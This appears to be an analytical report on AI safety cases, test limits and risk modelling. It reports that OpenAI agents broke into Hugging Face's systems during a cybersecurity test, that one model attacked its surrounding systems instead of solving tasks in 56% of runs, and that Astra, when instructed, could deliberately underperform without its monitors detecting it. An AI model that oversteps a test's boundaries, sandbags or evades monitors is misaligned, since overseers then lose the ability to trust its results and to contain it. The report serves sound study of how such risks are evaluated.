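A separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report, as did METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had no financial relationship with the company. METR saw a fuller version and could ask staff for information. Both groups disagreed with some details but accepted that the risk was very low. Their agreement is a good check against careless or self-serving reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the list of pathways is complete, because both groups started from Anthropic's list and much of the same evidence.

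The report also came out about six months after Opus 4, so people had been using the model without the finished argument. Anthropic has since committed to reports on all future models that advance the frontier, and Bowman expects them to come out faster.

### When the test is the hazard

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, an assurance about those products could have been correct without covering the testing in which the harm occurred. Nuclear analysts made a similar omission when they estimated a reactor's risk at full power but not during shutdown.

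The incident undermines the assumption that a test environment is isolated, on which many safety claims may depend. Anyone writing a safety case that relies on containment during tests should now treat that assumption as less certain and check whether several arguments depend on it. The incident also supports Bowman's doubts about arguing from a lack of ability. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to call the risk from Opus 4 very low, since it involved another company's newer models and was not a catastrophe.

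OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also built a new test that gives a model very hard tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

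That is a large improvement, but as with failure-free tests of software, the upper bound on the rate of attempts depends on the number of tests. A hundred independent tests without an attempt would give 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3% in similar circumstances. OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, so the result is weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

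### Why test results can be too low or too high

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts might reveal more capability. Sometimes testers don't even see the model's normal performance. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search. It then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of questions.

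Missing an ability is most serious when a developer uses a model's failure on a test to rule out danger. In the earlier example, every dangerous model passed the tests, so a model that failed was safe. If 30% of dangerous models instead fail because testers don't bring out their full abilities, a model that fails still has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is twice the level at which the developer should act.

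A model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI found this mainly by telling the model to do it, so it isn't evidence that Astra does so unprompted. But it means monitoring can't be relied on to expose the behaviour. It also makes Astra's clean record on the sabotage test harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test could produce the same record.

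Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. ChatGPT agent can look up answers online, so it may score well on a reasoning test without reasoning. In an earlier OpenAI document, o3 with web access scored 43% on a test of correcting laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI removed more of this contamination, o3 and every other model it tested fell below the median expert.

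The choice of questions can have the same effect. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten very hard biology questions, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a model only as capable as o3, but with different strengths, would probably also have scored higher. Simplified test conditions can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI notes that its simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an attack, and fewer distractions than a real network.

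OpenAI calculates confidence intervals by resampling a model's attempts at each problem, and warns that this can make the intervals too narrow. If a model always solves the same four problems out of ten and never solves the others, resampling its attempts gives 40% every time. But if the ten problems are a random sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for the model's success rate on that set runs from about 12% to 74%.

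People may read a benchmark score as the probability of real-world harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity, about twice the rate. Requests involving hate or toxicity are also more common, so the estimated frequency of failures is about six times as high, at 1 in 15,000 of all requests compared with 1 in 90,000 for self-harm.

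That calculation suits ordinary users better than determined attackers, who can try again. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be lower, because OpenAI monitors accounts, or higher, because attackers learn from their failures. A refusal rate is useful for comparing two models on the same test, but estimating risk from it requires more information.

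### Modelling the path from ability to harm

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, propose using risk models to supply that information. An analyst would first set out the steps that lead from a dangerous ability to harm, as in a fault tree, then estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. In their view, a test score is an input to such a model and can't replace its result.

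Suppose 50 groups a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, 2% succeed, and each success costs £10 million. The expected loss is £10 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to £15 million. If it also makes the attack easy enough to attract another 50 groups, the expected loss rises to £30 million. The model's test score is the same in both cases, but in the second case most of the extra harm comes from the additional groups.

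Touzet and colleagues recommend using structured expert judgment to estimate uncertain inputs, and running simulations that allow for dependence between those inputs. Developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits on acceptable risk. Touzet and colleagues also want firm guarantees against the worst outcomes, because all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, combine such guarantees with probability estimates. They accept that such guarantees will be difficult to provide while nobody can explain in detail how an AI model works.

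In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) doubts that a numerical target makes sense yet. Aviation can set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures because engineers have failure records, well-defined ways for an aircraft to fail, and fairly stable conditions. AI researchers have none of these. Navaie instead calls for "very conservative inference", which means scrutinising every safety claim as though it were false and demanding more evidence the worse the possible harm. This raises the standard for accepting a claim without requiring anyone to overstate a probability.

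It does require independent checks, which seem to be rare. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. With only ten papers, the 95% interval for the share with independent checks reaches 28%.

Navaie's objection is a good reason not to treat a risk model's output as a measured frequency, but a weaker reason not to build the model. In the cyberattack example, a developer who had no idea of the true loss would still learn from the model that the number of new attackers mattered more than a one-point rise in the success rate, and could look for evidence about that number.

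### Two charges of false assurance

Safety engineers at the University of York have criticised AI developers for leaving out most of what a safety case is for. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that developers mainly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. Feakins et al. want the case for an AI system to begin with the first design choices, including what data to train on, and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise, they warn, it may become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made.

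They acknowledge that some AI researchers have begun to discuss earlier stages of development. A developer could also reply that the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers choose each part of an engine and know what it does, but Touzet and colleagues point out that training produces a model's inner workings, which nobody specifies by hand. Good decisions during training are therefore weaker evidence of safety than good decisions in an engine's design, so a model's safety case has to rely more on tests. But the break-in at Hugging Face supports the York group's main point, because it happened before any release decision that a usual safety case would have covered.

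Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more sweeping criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the views are their own, and they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with current knowledge. They reviewed the published safety policies of five developers, the latest from March 2025. None of the policies stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or provided for estimating probabilities. Several treated test results as an upper limit on what a model could do, although tests show only a lower limit. Anthropic's policy left out the risk from highly persuasive models on the grounds that it was too poorly understood, which Collman and colleagues consider a reason for more concern. They suspect that companies avoid honest estimates because the results would be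 alarming.

Later decisions make it harder to claim that developers always take reassuring test results at face value. OpenAI explicitly called its tests a lower bound in July 2025, and both companies have applied safeguards because of risks they couldn't rule out. These decisions don't address the complaint about probabilities, because a company can say it "cannot rule out" a risk without estimating how likely it is.

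The other possible reply, which Bowman and Navaie give, is that the statistics needed for a meaningful number don't exist. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess, as long as the developer states its uncertainty and updates it, and they mention NASA as an organisation that publishes such figures. NASA's history also shows the danger of relying on them, since its managers' estimate of the Shuttle's risk was far too optimistic. But because the managers gave a number, Feynman could work out what it implied and challenge it, which he could not have done if they had only called the risk "very low".
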